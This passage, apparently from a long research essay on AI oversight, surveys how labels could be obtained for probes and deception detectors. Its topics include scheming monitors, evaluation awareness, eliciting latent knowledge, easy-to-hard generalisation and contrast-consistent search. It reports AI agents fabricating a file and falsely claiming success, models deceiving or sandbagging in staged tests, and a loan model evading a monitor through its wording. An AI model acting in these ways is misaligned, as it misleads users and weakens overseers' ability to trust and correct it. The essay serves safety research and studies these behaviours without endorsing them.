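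According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of its internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them during OpenAI's own deliberate tests. No real conversation set off the highest level, which covers coherent scheming. That is good news if the monitor works, but it leaves OpenAI with no real example of coherent scheming to check the monitor against. The monitor did flag everything that employees had separately reported, but those were all cases that a person could notice.

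For the same reason, a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose engineers check 300 approvals of small changes and find nothing wrong. If the model fails at a rate $p$, the chance of 300 clean checks in a row is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. So the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To bring that bound down to ten in a million, it would need about 300,000 clean checks. The calculation also assumes that the 300 are a random sample of the cases it is about. These were small changes, so the result puts no limit at all on how often the model fails on payment rewrites.

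Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a partial way round the numbers. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. Instead of recording only whether the model misbehaved on a test query, the researchers estimated the probability $p$ that it would, which is often tiny but above zero. They converted each probability into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. If $\psi_n$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

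$$\log \frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi_n + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. This is a straight line, so the researchers could fit it to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk.

This is a clever way to learn about rare failures from tests in which none occurred, but it requires a way to recognise them. Jones and colleagues mostly looked for particular words, such as a key ingredient in instructions for making a dangerous chemical. The bank has no such marker for an approval given for a bad reason. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same population as those in real use, so forecasts based on date formats would not apply to payment systems.

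### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The bank could instead wait for failures. Whenever an approved change turned out to be faulty, an engineer would label it and the developers would retrain the model. This is a good plan for many uses of AI, and Paul Christiano describes the conditions for it in *Low stakes alignment*. In Christiano's sense, a situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. The system only has to behave well on average over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This also requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt the training process or take control from people.

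Under these conditions, nobody has to anticipate the difficult cases, because the model can train on whatever decisions come up. If the bank moved to a new programming language, the model's reviews might get worse for a while, then recover as examples in the new language arrived, and the mistakes in between would do little harm.

Christiano gives a formal version. Let $T$ be the number of decisions, $\rho$ the most that one decision can cost, and $k$ the number of decisions that go by before training catches up. The aim is for the model's total shortfall, compared with a model that does what people want, to be at most of the order of

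$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

Suppose a bad decision costs at most 10 dollars and 100 decisions go by before retraining. Ignoring a constant factor, the shortfall over a million decisions is a million dollars, or one dollar per decision. Over a hundred million decisions it falls to ten cents per decision, because the total shortfall grows with $\sqrt{T}$ rather than $T$. Theory guarantees this kind of bound only for simpler learning problems than training a neural network, but Christiano thinks it is reasonable to expect something similar for neural networks.

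Now suppose one decision can cost a billion dollars. The bound for a million decisions becomes 100 trillion dollars, which is too large to be useful. Retraining can only improve the decisions that come after a mistake. If the payment code empties the bank's reserves in an afternoon, the bank gets a clear label too late to use it, because it has no further decisions to make.

Low stakes don't guarantee labels either. Under Christiano's definition, a single decision can't do much harm, but people may still be unable to tell whether it was good. Christiano imagines a world where every big change has to be made in tiny pieces over thousands of days, and argues that AI could still do great harm there if people couldn't understand the pieces. The bank's model, for example, might approve a thousand small changes that each look harmless but together let payments skip a security check. This is partly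 why Christiano thinks a good training objective will probably require something like knowing what the model knows.

Asking for help is another possible remedy for irreversible errors. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a system that makes a series of decisions, each with some chance of avoiding catastrophe. They multiply these chances rather than averaging them, so small risks accumulate. With a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each decision, the chance of avoiding it across 10,000 decisions is only 37%. The system can ask a mentor what to do, but they prove that in the worst case it must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

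But they also show that if the mentor's way of deciding is learnable in a standard technical sense, and advice about one case is nearly right for similar cases, the system can ask the mentor less and less often and still end up almost as safe as the mentor. So learning is possible even when some errors are irreversible, provided a good mentor exists. For the payment rewrite, the mentor would have to be an engineer who knows the right answer, and the bank doesn't have one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers a system that has no mentor but can decline to act when a case looks unfamiliar. Declining would protect the bank but leave the rewrite unreviewed.

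Deliberately producing a dangerous example can be as harmful as waiting for one to occur. If the bank wanted to know whether the model would approve a change that let the model move money without permission, testing this in the live payment system would put real money at risk. A sensible bank would use a copy of the system instead, but the resulting label would only describe the model's behaviour in the copy, which may differ from its behaviour in the live system.

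### Outcomes without reasons

Suppose the double payments show up in the accounts after a month, the sums are small, and the bank gets the money back. The bank now has a trustworthy label for a large code change, but the label describes only the code, not the model's reason for approving it. The accounts would look the same whatever that reason was, even though different reasons call for different repairs.

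If the model approved a sound change for a bad reason, nothing in the accounts would draw attention to it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of benchmarks for deception, finds a similar gap in research on language models. Researchers can often show that an output is false by comparing it with the truth, but to show that a model is strategically deceiving someone, they have to detect a goal.

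### When staged deception may not be deception

Researchers can stage failures, which avoids both the rarity and the harm of real ones. The bank could plant a hundred faults in its copy of the payment system, give the model some incentive to hide them, and collect as many examples as it liked. But the model may detect that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one frontier model was misaligned, because its outputs so often stated that it was being tested. Telling a model that the situation is real doesn't help much. In the experiments of *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions described a real deployment still estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were in a test.

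Staging tests more realistically helps to some extent. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes two techniques. In one, the model that simulates the environment drafts several possible next steps, revises them using suggestions from a copy of the tested model on how to make them look more realistic, and continues with the most convincing one. The other runs the tested model inside the kind of software that real coding agents use. Combining the two made the tests more realistic than using either alone.

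Even if a model treats a test scenario as real, it may not be doing what the researchers think. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue this in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. To test a detector for this, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper argues that the field lacks such examples, and that this is the main obstacle to progress.

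Labels are missing for high-risk cases because they depend on what the model believes and wants. A biologist can mostly assume that an animal wants food, safety and a mate, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both beliefs and wants are uncertain. Its beliefs also shift easily with the prompt, and if it only produces text, it takes no actions that could contradict what it says.

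One of the three problems Smith and colleagues describe is telling strategic deception from reflex. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any thought about what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, and only this last kind of deception is strategic. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications from rewards that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began summarising applicants from disfavoured groups in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It could have planned this, or training could have given it a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, but it would take further experiments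 to tell. One could test the dog by seeing whether it still whines at an owner who is clearly sceptical, and test a model by changing what it has reason to believe and seeing whether its behaviour changes too.

Role-play is another problem. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a secret service agent who knows of a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, in a passage full of stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. This counts as dishonest under MASK's rules, but Gemini seems to have treated the prompt as a fiction-writing exercise, and an actor who plays a liar isn't lying to the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess the job of whoever wrote such a prompt, it very often said AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications.

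The remaining problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a belief in one setting and call it a lie when the model contradicts that belief in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different model, and it then claimed to be Qwen. They conclude that the instruction probably changed Gemini's belief, so the claim was an honest mistake, even though it looks like a lie. Gemini held to the claim under ordinary questioning and gave it up only when they presented strong evidence or used prompts that resembled attempts to break its safety training. When they instead told it to pretend to be Qwen, asking it to stop role-playing was enough to make it drop the claim.

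All three problems could affect the bank's staged tests. A model that doesn't report a planted fault might be following a habit from training, going along with an obvious exercise, or believing the bank's statement that the code is fine.

### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways round these problems. They think that all five have some value and that none is enough.

The most promising approach is probably to ignore intent and look for known falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing them to be false. These are much easier to produce than strategic deception, and a detector for them would catch any deceiver that lies outright. However, researchers would still need to know what the model believes, so Smith and colleagues expect the same three problems to recur. A model can have a trained habit of saying something false, and it isn't clear whether a line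 spoken in a role counts as a falsehood.

In a reply to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* on the forum LessWrong, one researcher who works on lie detection defended this workaround, arguing that whether a model believes a statement is a clear and measurable fact for many factual statements. That seems right for plain facts such as the capital of France, but the argument is less reassuring when the question is whether a model believes that a forty-thousand-line program is sound.

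A second workaround is to take labels from the model's chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for the models of the time, but note that this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent. A detector that did well on these labels might only be picking up the written words. In November 2025, Smith and colleagues could still assume that a model had to write out its reasoning to carry out complex deception. GPT-6 Astra's results without written reasoning make that assumption much less safe.

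Researchers can also train a belief or a secret into a model and then treat it as known, but they have to check that the training worked, using the same methods as for any other belief. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of such test models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They also point out that the method is circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build only lies that they can already detect in some setting.

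Studying deception that arises during ordinary work avoids some of these problems. A coding agent's actions are better evidence of its beliefs than what it says. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this kind of research. But natural behaviour usually has more possible explanations than behaviour in a designed experiment, and current models may not deceive strategically during ordinary work at all.

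The last workaround is to train a detector on simple deception and hope that it also works on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues object that nobody could show that it had worked without examples of strategic deception to test it on, though they don't claim that it will fail. Without that evidence, a company is unlikely to halt a profitable release because a detector flagged the model.

One of their proposals needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally good players play a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets the lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector must be useful. The researchers would have to check that the detector hadn't just learned the game. In Werewolf, for example, the werewolves have the most reason to lie, so a detector could do well by identifying the werewolves.

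Another commenter on LessWrong doubts that the distinction between deceiving and playing a deceiver means much for language models, because they may not have a real character underneath the roles. The commenter thinks what matters for safety is whether a model would drop the role if the stakes became real, but notes that this is hard to test without creating real stakes. I see no easy test either.

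### Labels that the bank could get

Some serious failures can still be labelled, because many failures leave traces that anyone with the records can check. Zhang and colleagues had agents do everyday tasks in simulated apps under pressure, such as a broken tool or an order from somebody in authority. One agent had to forward an email containing a return shipping label, but it couldn't open the label file. It wrote its own file, gave it the original name, sent it, and told the user that it had sent the return label. It got a higher score for completing the task than an agent that admitted the problem. But the log recorded what the first agent had done, so a reviewer could label its report as false without knowing its motives.

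Zhang and colleagues used a language model to compare the agents' reports with the logs. Among the runs the language model could decide, the share with misleading reports ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to about 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They deliberately label only what an agent reported, not its intent.

*Telling FIBS* applies a similar idea to known falsehoods. The labels on its 163,016 training transcripts mostly depend on whether a model contradicts something already established in the conversation, such as the result of a tool it has just used. Each transcript contains everything needed to label it, so the same data can be used for many models. The researchers estimate that only about 0.7% of the labels are wrong. This is good evidence against the claim that deception can't be labelled at scale, although most of the conversations are artificial.

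Labels are less certain when the transcript doesn't contain the truth. The same researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. Their probe flagged 94% of the denials made to business customers, but only 2% of those made to users of the free service, with whom the model had learned to behave normally. They suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when talking to a free user. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials, but it is hard to rule out that they were lies it failed to detect.

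Experts can supply some labels too, especially if a detector selects what they look at. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) labelled training data using a lie detector that sent suspicious responses to expensive trusted reviewers. Undetected deception fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. That is encouraging, but the reviewers still have to be able to recognise a deceptive response.

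The bank could label some large changes through expert review or from faults that surface later. Real faults are rare, so it could also plant some, which would do no harm as long as they stayed in a copy of the system. The resulting collection would have thousands of sound small changes and only a few faulty large ones, an imbalance that can distort training. It would also contain no real example of an irreversible failure, because the bank can't risk waiting for one.

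The model's reason for approving the rewrite is harder to label, but the records can sometimes be used to rule out a false explanation. If the model's explanation is that it traced the payments, and the log shows that it never opened the payment files, the explanation is false. If it did open them, we can't tell from the log whether anything it read there affected the approval.

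## Training on labelled easy cases and applying the result to hard ones

The bank does have thousands of small changes reliably labelled as sound or faulty code. It could train a probe on those and run it on the payment rewrite, without having to label any rewrites. This would work only if whatever separates sound code from faulty code in the model's activations for a twelve-line change still does so for a forty-thousand-line rewrite. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation, and it is the main alternative to unsupervised methods. If it works well enough, the fourth premise of Varma's argument fails, and the shortage of labels matters much less.

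### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the best-known worry about this plan in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the ARC report that named the research problem. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system carries out plans that they would approve of. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so one might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow to have predicted the footage.

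Their first proposal is essentially the bank's plan. They add a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Then they use it on scenes where people are unsure.

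Training could produce either of two different reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal representation of the vault into an answer. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is. The human simulator uses only the footage and the planned actions to work out what a person would believe after seeing them.

| What happens | What a person watching would believe | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
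|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it out in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A robber slowly raises a screen showing a film of the diamond, then takes it | It is gone | No | No |
| A robber raises the same screen between two camera frames, then takes it | It is there | No | Yes |

People can label the first three scenes correctly, so those can go into the training set. They would get the last one wrong. Training minimises the average error on the labelled scenes,

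$$L(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(R(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a scene, $y_i$ its label, $R(x_i)$ the reporter's answer and $\ell$ a penalty for a wrong answer. The two reporters give the same answers to all $n$ scenes, so $L$ is the same for both, and adding more easy scenes doesn't change that. Mistakes in the labels make matters worse. If the bank's engineers wrongly passed 10 of 2,000 small changes, a probe that predicted their verdicts would match all 2,000 labels, while one that read whether the code was sound would match only 1,990.

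Christiano and colleagues think it plausible at first sight that training would still find the direct translator, because the predictor already represents what is going on and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. But the training data doesn't determine whether it will, and they want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method if they can tell one coherent story in which it fails. They fear that a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after the systems pass human level, with little warning.

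"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers getting better labels from someone who secretly operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels the scenes truthfully. This gives correct labels for scenes that would deceive an observer. However, a reporter could match those labels by simulating a very thorough observer who checks for every trick a person might think of. That reporter would still miss an attack that exploited physics no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

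These counterexamples matter less to the bank than to ARC. An engineer who saw the double payment would understand it at once, though one reading forty thousand lines would probably miss it. The bank could therefore have one team plant such faults and label them for a probe, much as the secret operator labels the vault scenes. A probe that simulated a very thorough engineer would be good enough to catch this fault, and would fail only on faults that no engineer could recognise.

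In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Several relied on finding a property other than accuracy that only the direct translator would have. In one, the robber raises the screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames. The world barely changes from one attempt to the next, and the direct translator's answers barely change either, but the human simulator abruptly switches from "gone" to "there". Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump. ARC replied that a small change in the predictor's activations need not correspond to a small change in the world. For example, if the predictor stored its picture of the vault as sentences, inserting the word "not" would barely change the activations but would greatly change the state of the vault they described.

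The problems above are ways training on easy cases could go wrong. Experiments are needed to tell how often it does, and many have had good results.

### School questions and college questions

The most direct test comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), which used four collections of questions: school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, trivia that requires combining several facts, and arithmetic word problems. It measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert rating, length and the number of reasoning steps. For school science, easy meant grades 3 to 5 and hard meant grade 8. For the high-school and college questions, easy meant high school and hard meant college. For the word problems, easy meant two or three steps and hard meant six to eleven.

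Each model received a few labelled examples, either all easy or all hard, and then answered only hard questions. Some models saw eight or ten examples in the prompt. In other runs the researchers used 160 examples to train a linear probe on the activations or to adjust the model itself. They measured success by the share of the benefit of hard labels that easy labels could supply:

$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

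All three terms are accuracies on hard questions, measured after training on easy examples, hard examples or no examples. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, training on easy ones has recovered 80% of the gap between 50% and 60%.

Llama-2-70b, the largest model in Meta's Llama 2 family, usually recovered between 70% and 100%. When the examples were given in the prompt, easy and hard ones worked equally well on both sets of science questions. On the college questions, the share recovered stayed near 100% as models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. When hard labels cost twice as much to collect, spending the same budget on easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Easy labels also gave higher accuracy when 10% of them and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. A label for a payment rewrite costs the bank far more than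 twice as much as a label for a date format, and is more likely to be wrong.

The benefit fell as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew, though less than one might expect. On college questions, training on eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade questions recovered 57%.

Ten questions for eight-year-olds can help a model with college chemistry, even though they can't have taught it any chemistry. Hase and colleagues suggest that the model learned the chemistry during pretraining, and that the examples prompt it to give correct answers, whatever the difficulty. To check that the examples did more than show the format, they tried trivially simple questions in the same format and found that the difficulty of the examples still made a difference. Earlier experiments on BERT, a much smaller model, had found that training on easy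 data worked less well than training on hard data, which fits the idea that a model needs to have learned a lot beforehand. This explanation is encouraging for the bank, whose probe only has to find a verdict that the model has already reached.

However, this measure can make a method look better than it is. It gives the share of the available benefit that the method recovers, so if training on hard labels brings a model to 60% accuracy, a method that recovers the whole gap still leaves the model wrong on four answers in ten.

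A larger follow-up was less favourable. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, set human opinions of difficulty aside and ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had answered them. They used item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together. In its simplest version,

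$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \sigma(\theta_j - b_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty and $\sigma$ is the same function as in a probe. With this finer ranking, Kordi and colleagues found that transfer between levels of difficulty was often limited. Neither easy nor hard training data brought consistent improvements across the whole range, and they warn against taking shortcuts on difficulty.

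The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measure difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues found that even their own seven measures agreed only weakly with one another. When most models get a question wrong, it is often because they never learned the answer, so no choice of examples could elicit it. The bank hopes its payment code is hard for engineers to check but fairly easy for the model. School grade is a closer stand-in for this kind of difficulty than a ranking by models' mistakes. But if the code is hard for the model too, Kordi and colleagues' result is more relevant, and the bank may not know which situation it is in.

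### Probes on models trained to give wrong answers

The models in these experiments were answering as well as they could, but the bank has to allow for a model that represents the code as faulty and approves it anyway. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes models built so that their answers can differ from what they represent in this way. Eight open models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters were each trained separately on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, which made 96 "quirky" models. Training rewarded the right answer if the prompt contained the name Alice and a particular kind of mistake if it contained the name Bob. In the addition set, for example, the Bob rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so with Bob in the prompt the model should call 41 + 23 = 74 true and 41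 + 23 = 64 false.

The easiest quarter of each set counted as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. An addition question was harder the larger its smaller number, and a question about a city was harder the fewer people lived there. In the main test, the researchers trained a probe on Alice's easy questions and applied it to Bob's hard ones. This is a harder test than that of Hase and colleagues because the questions change from Alice's to Bob's as well as from easy to hard. The training data is also somewhat ambiguous, as in the vault example. In Alice's prompts the right answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe could learn to read either of them, and the two differ only in Bob's prompts.

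The best method was an ordinary linear probe that looked at a contrast pair, meaning the same question completed once with each of its two possible answers. The researchers scored it by

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts. On hard questions, these averaged 0.53 and 0.87. The probe trained on easy questions reached 0.79, which recovers 75% of the gap between them. When the name changed but the difficulty stayed the same, it recovered 89%. So the models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one, and labels from easy, honest cases were enough to recover most of that information.

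Recovery varied widely around the average. It was 92% for judging whether a review was positive or negative, but only 40% for a set of science questions. In two other sets, the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so the floor and ceiling were too close together for the measure to mean much. Recovery also depended on how the questions were worded. In Mistral 7B, mixing ten or more prompt styles cut average recovery across all probing methods from 63% to 41%, although the best method dropped only from 87% to 83%.

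Results also depended on the layer. Probes on middle layers mostly followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed whatever the model was about to output. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer whose margin over guessing on held-out easy questions was at least 95% of the best layer's. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, they would take the first to reach 0.88. The bank could apply this rule using only its small changes. But the researchers settled on the rule partly because they could see which layers worked in Bob's prompts, which required knowing the answers.

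They also tried something less ambitious, which was to detect when a model's output should not be trusted without working out the right answer. For each question they collected the probe readings from every layer into a list $x$. From Alice's easy questions they computed the average list $\mu$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ describing how the readings vary together. The distance

$$d = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

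is large when a set of readings is unlike the ones that Alice's easy questions produce. With the best probes, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. The later tests on quirky models by Johnston and colleagues were more sobering, since none of their detectors worked for every model and task.

Mallen and colleagues suggest a use very similar to the bank's. Suppose developers train a model to write complex code, and some of the training examples contain security flaws. The model may learn to write flawed code whenever a prompt resembles those examples. People could train a probe on code they are sure about and use it to check the rest. Their results on true-or-false sums make this worth trying, though code is very different from sums.

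### Deception probes trained on instructed lies

Cases can also be easy to label because researchers told the model how to behave. If they tell a model to lie about the capital of France, and it does, they have a fairly good label for dishonesty with almost no effort. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, trained probes on simple examples of this kind and tested them on more realistic deception. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and compared several kinds of probe. Their tests included a scenario in which the model conceals insider trading and another in which it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation.

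Ordinary logistic regression, the kind of probe described for the bank, did best at separating deceptive responses from transcripts unrelated to deception. Performance was broadly similar when the comparison was with honest responses. The first comparison matters because most conversations a monitor checks in daily use are ordinary, and it must not flag many of them. The second helps to show whether a probe has learned more than the topic. Probes trained on crude, instructed lies therefore also detected lies told in service of a goal, at least in staged scenarios. The doubts that Smith and colleagues raised leave it uncertain whether those scenarios contained real strategic deception.

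The probes that Zhang and colleagues trained to catch misleading reports by AI agents add a further kind of transfer. The agents in their test were Gemini models, but the probes used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the Gemini transcripts. This could be very practical for a bank that can't access the internals of the model it uses. But such a probe can only detect signs of deception that GLM's activations represent when it processes the transcript. If Gemini's activations contained information about a fault that left no trace in the text, GLM's activations wouldn't contain it either.

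At a false alarm rate of 2%, the researchers caught 57% of the runs with outright false claims, but only 36% when they also counted concealment and evasive wording, even though the AUROC was still 0.943. This sensitivity to the threshold is a particular problem for the bank, which would have to set its threshold using small changes. If readings for large changes were all slightly higher or lower, the alarm could go off for all of them or none, even with a perfect ranking of large changes.

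Some labels remain easy to get in hard cases. An engineer who can't tell whether the payment rewrite is sound can still tell that a mistake in it would be serious. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations in this sense, such as requests for investment advice. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, their best kind of probe rivalled specially trained language models while using up to a million times less computation. The bank could use such a probe to decide which approvals its engineers should read.

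### Hard questions with known answers

Hase and colleagues needed the correct answers to score any of these methods on hard cases, so they could only test questions that people have labelled reliably. They acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions nobody can answer, such as unsolved problems in science. They also couldn't rule out that the test questions had appeared in the models' training text, so the models may have remembered some of the answers.

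A high score on hard questions with known answers also doesn't show whether a probe is the direct translator or a simulator of well-informed people. The answer to a college chemistry question is in the textbooks, so a probe that reads "what a chemist would say" scores as well as one that reads "what is true". The two probes differ only where chemists are wrong, and those questions have no answer key.

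The results do count against a cruder failure. Training on third-grade questions could have produced a model that answers like somebody who knows only third-grade science, but it didn't. Similarly, labels from small changes probably wouldn't limit the bank's probe to the kinds of fault found in them. This supports the plan, and may be enough for many of the bank's faults.

Training also gave the models in these experiments no reason to treat easy and hard cases differently. Nobody had rewarded Llama-2 for honesty about third-grade science but for something else about college science. The quirky models behaved differently when the name Bob appeared, but they made Bob's mistakes on easy and hard questions alike. In the bank's case, the model's behaviour may depend on how hard a change is to check. Suppose its developers trained it on feedback from engineers who read small changes line by line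 and judged large ones by the test report. Training would then have rewarded tracing the code in small changes and trusting the tests in large ones. A probe trained on small changes would find the result of the tracing. In a large change, the model might never compute that result, but the probe would still return a number.

A modified quirky model could test for this. Researchers would train it to answer correctly when a question is easy and by a flawed rule when it is hard, with no name in the prompt to mark the difference. They would then check whether a probe trained on the easy questions still finds the right answers to the hard ones. In 2026, researchers stress-tested both easy-to-hard probes and methods that use no human labels.

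### Whether methods without labels scale better

In Varma's talk, DeepMind researchers who would like to avoid labels concede that supervision is probably feasible in many average cases, and they call it a good place to start. They think avoiding supervision matters most in bad cases and in the worst case. Much of the bank's work looks average in this sense, since its engineers could understand most faults if somebody pointed them out.

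Collin Burns, first author on the contrast-consistent search paper, argues in a companion post (2022) for methods that use no labels at all. Burns thinks the biggest technical challenge in aligning systems much more capable than people is finding methods that generalise to settings people can't supervise. A method that relies on human feedback faces a sharp boundary at the limit of human ability, because people can't provide labels beyond it. For a method that uses no labels, there need be no fundamental difference between questions on either side of that limit, so its success on questions people can check may be meaningful evidence that it works on questions they can't.

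In the bank's case, an unsupervised method could learn from the activations for small changes and payment rewrites together, and the engineers would keep their verdicts for testing. The verdicts would then be more informative. A probe trained on two thousand verdicts may agree with the engineers because it has learned to predict what they would say, but this is a less likely explanation when the probe never saw a verdict.

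The problem of the vault's two reporters also applies to unsupervised methods. A model trained on human text can represent what a person would say, and Burns acknowledges that an unsupervised method could find that instead of what the model takes to be true. Burns guesses that current models may represent only what a person would say, while later ones will represent both. In that case, success with current models might not carry over to the later ones, which matter most.

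Burns hopes the problem will be manageable because a model probably represents only a small number of such truth-like features. If a method could list them all, a few extra facts would be enough to pick out the right one, since ten yes-or-no facts can distinguish 1,024 candidates. One suggestion is to test the features on questions far beyond human knowledge. The feature for what a person would say should be near 50%, because a person wouldn't know, while the feature for what the model believes should be close to 0% or 100%. This might work for an obscure question in physics. It fails in the vault example, because a person looking at a faked picture of the diamond is confident and wrong. An engineer whose tests have all passed may be confident and wrong in much the same way.

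Mallen and colleagues found evidence against part of the scaling argument. They trained two unsupervised methods from the original work by Burns and colleagues on Alice's easy questions, and the methods recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones, compared with 75% for the best supervised probe. Recovery fell to 15% for contrast-consistent search and 36% for the other method when the researchers trained the unsupervised methods on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. Being able to train on hard questions without labels is supposed to be an advantage of such methods, but Mallen and colleagues conclude that they "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised".

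That finding is serious, but it may depend on the set-up. When the researchers varied the prompts but ended each one by asking whether the statement was factually correct, the second method recovered 67% in Mistral 7B after training on everything, slightly more than after training on the easy questions alone. The unsupervised probes also rarely followed Bob's mistakes, so their scores on easy questions were a good guide to their scores on hard ones. Supervised probes were much less predictable. Predictability would be useful to the bank, which can measure only the easy score, but the unsupervised probes' easy scores were rather low. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a supervised method that also rarely follows Bob's mistakes.

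Supervised and unsupervised probes both rely on the model representing truth in a simple form. If soundness is one clear direction in the activations, a few hundred labels from small changes should be enough to find it, and a probe has little capacity to learn an elaborate simulation of an engineer instead. Training without labels won't make soundness easier to find if it is spread across the activations in some complicated way. To do better, an unsupervised method needs other information that distinguishes truth from everything else a model represents, which Burns proposed to get from logic.

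## Searching activations for answers that are logically consistent

Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. If the bank's model represents "this change is sound" as true, it should represent "this change is not sound" as false, and anyone can check that the two verdicts disagree without knowing which is right. Burns and colleagues thought few other features inside a language model would behave this way, so they searched the activations for a direction along which statements and their negations have opposite values, hoping it would represent the model's knowledge. They called the method contrast-consistent search (CCS).

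### From contrast pairs to an answer

Suppose the bank has several thousand changes and no verdicts on them. For each change, it writes one text that asks whether the change is sound and answers "Yes" ($x^+$), and a second that is identical except that its last word is "No" ($x^-$). One text in each contrast pair is true and the other is false, but nobody at the bank knows which. The bank runs both texts through the model and records the activations $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$ at the last token.

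These two lists of numbers differ partly because one text is true and the other false, and partly because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The bank wants to get rid of the difference in endings, which is probably the larger one. So it averages the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts:

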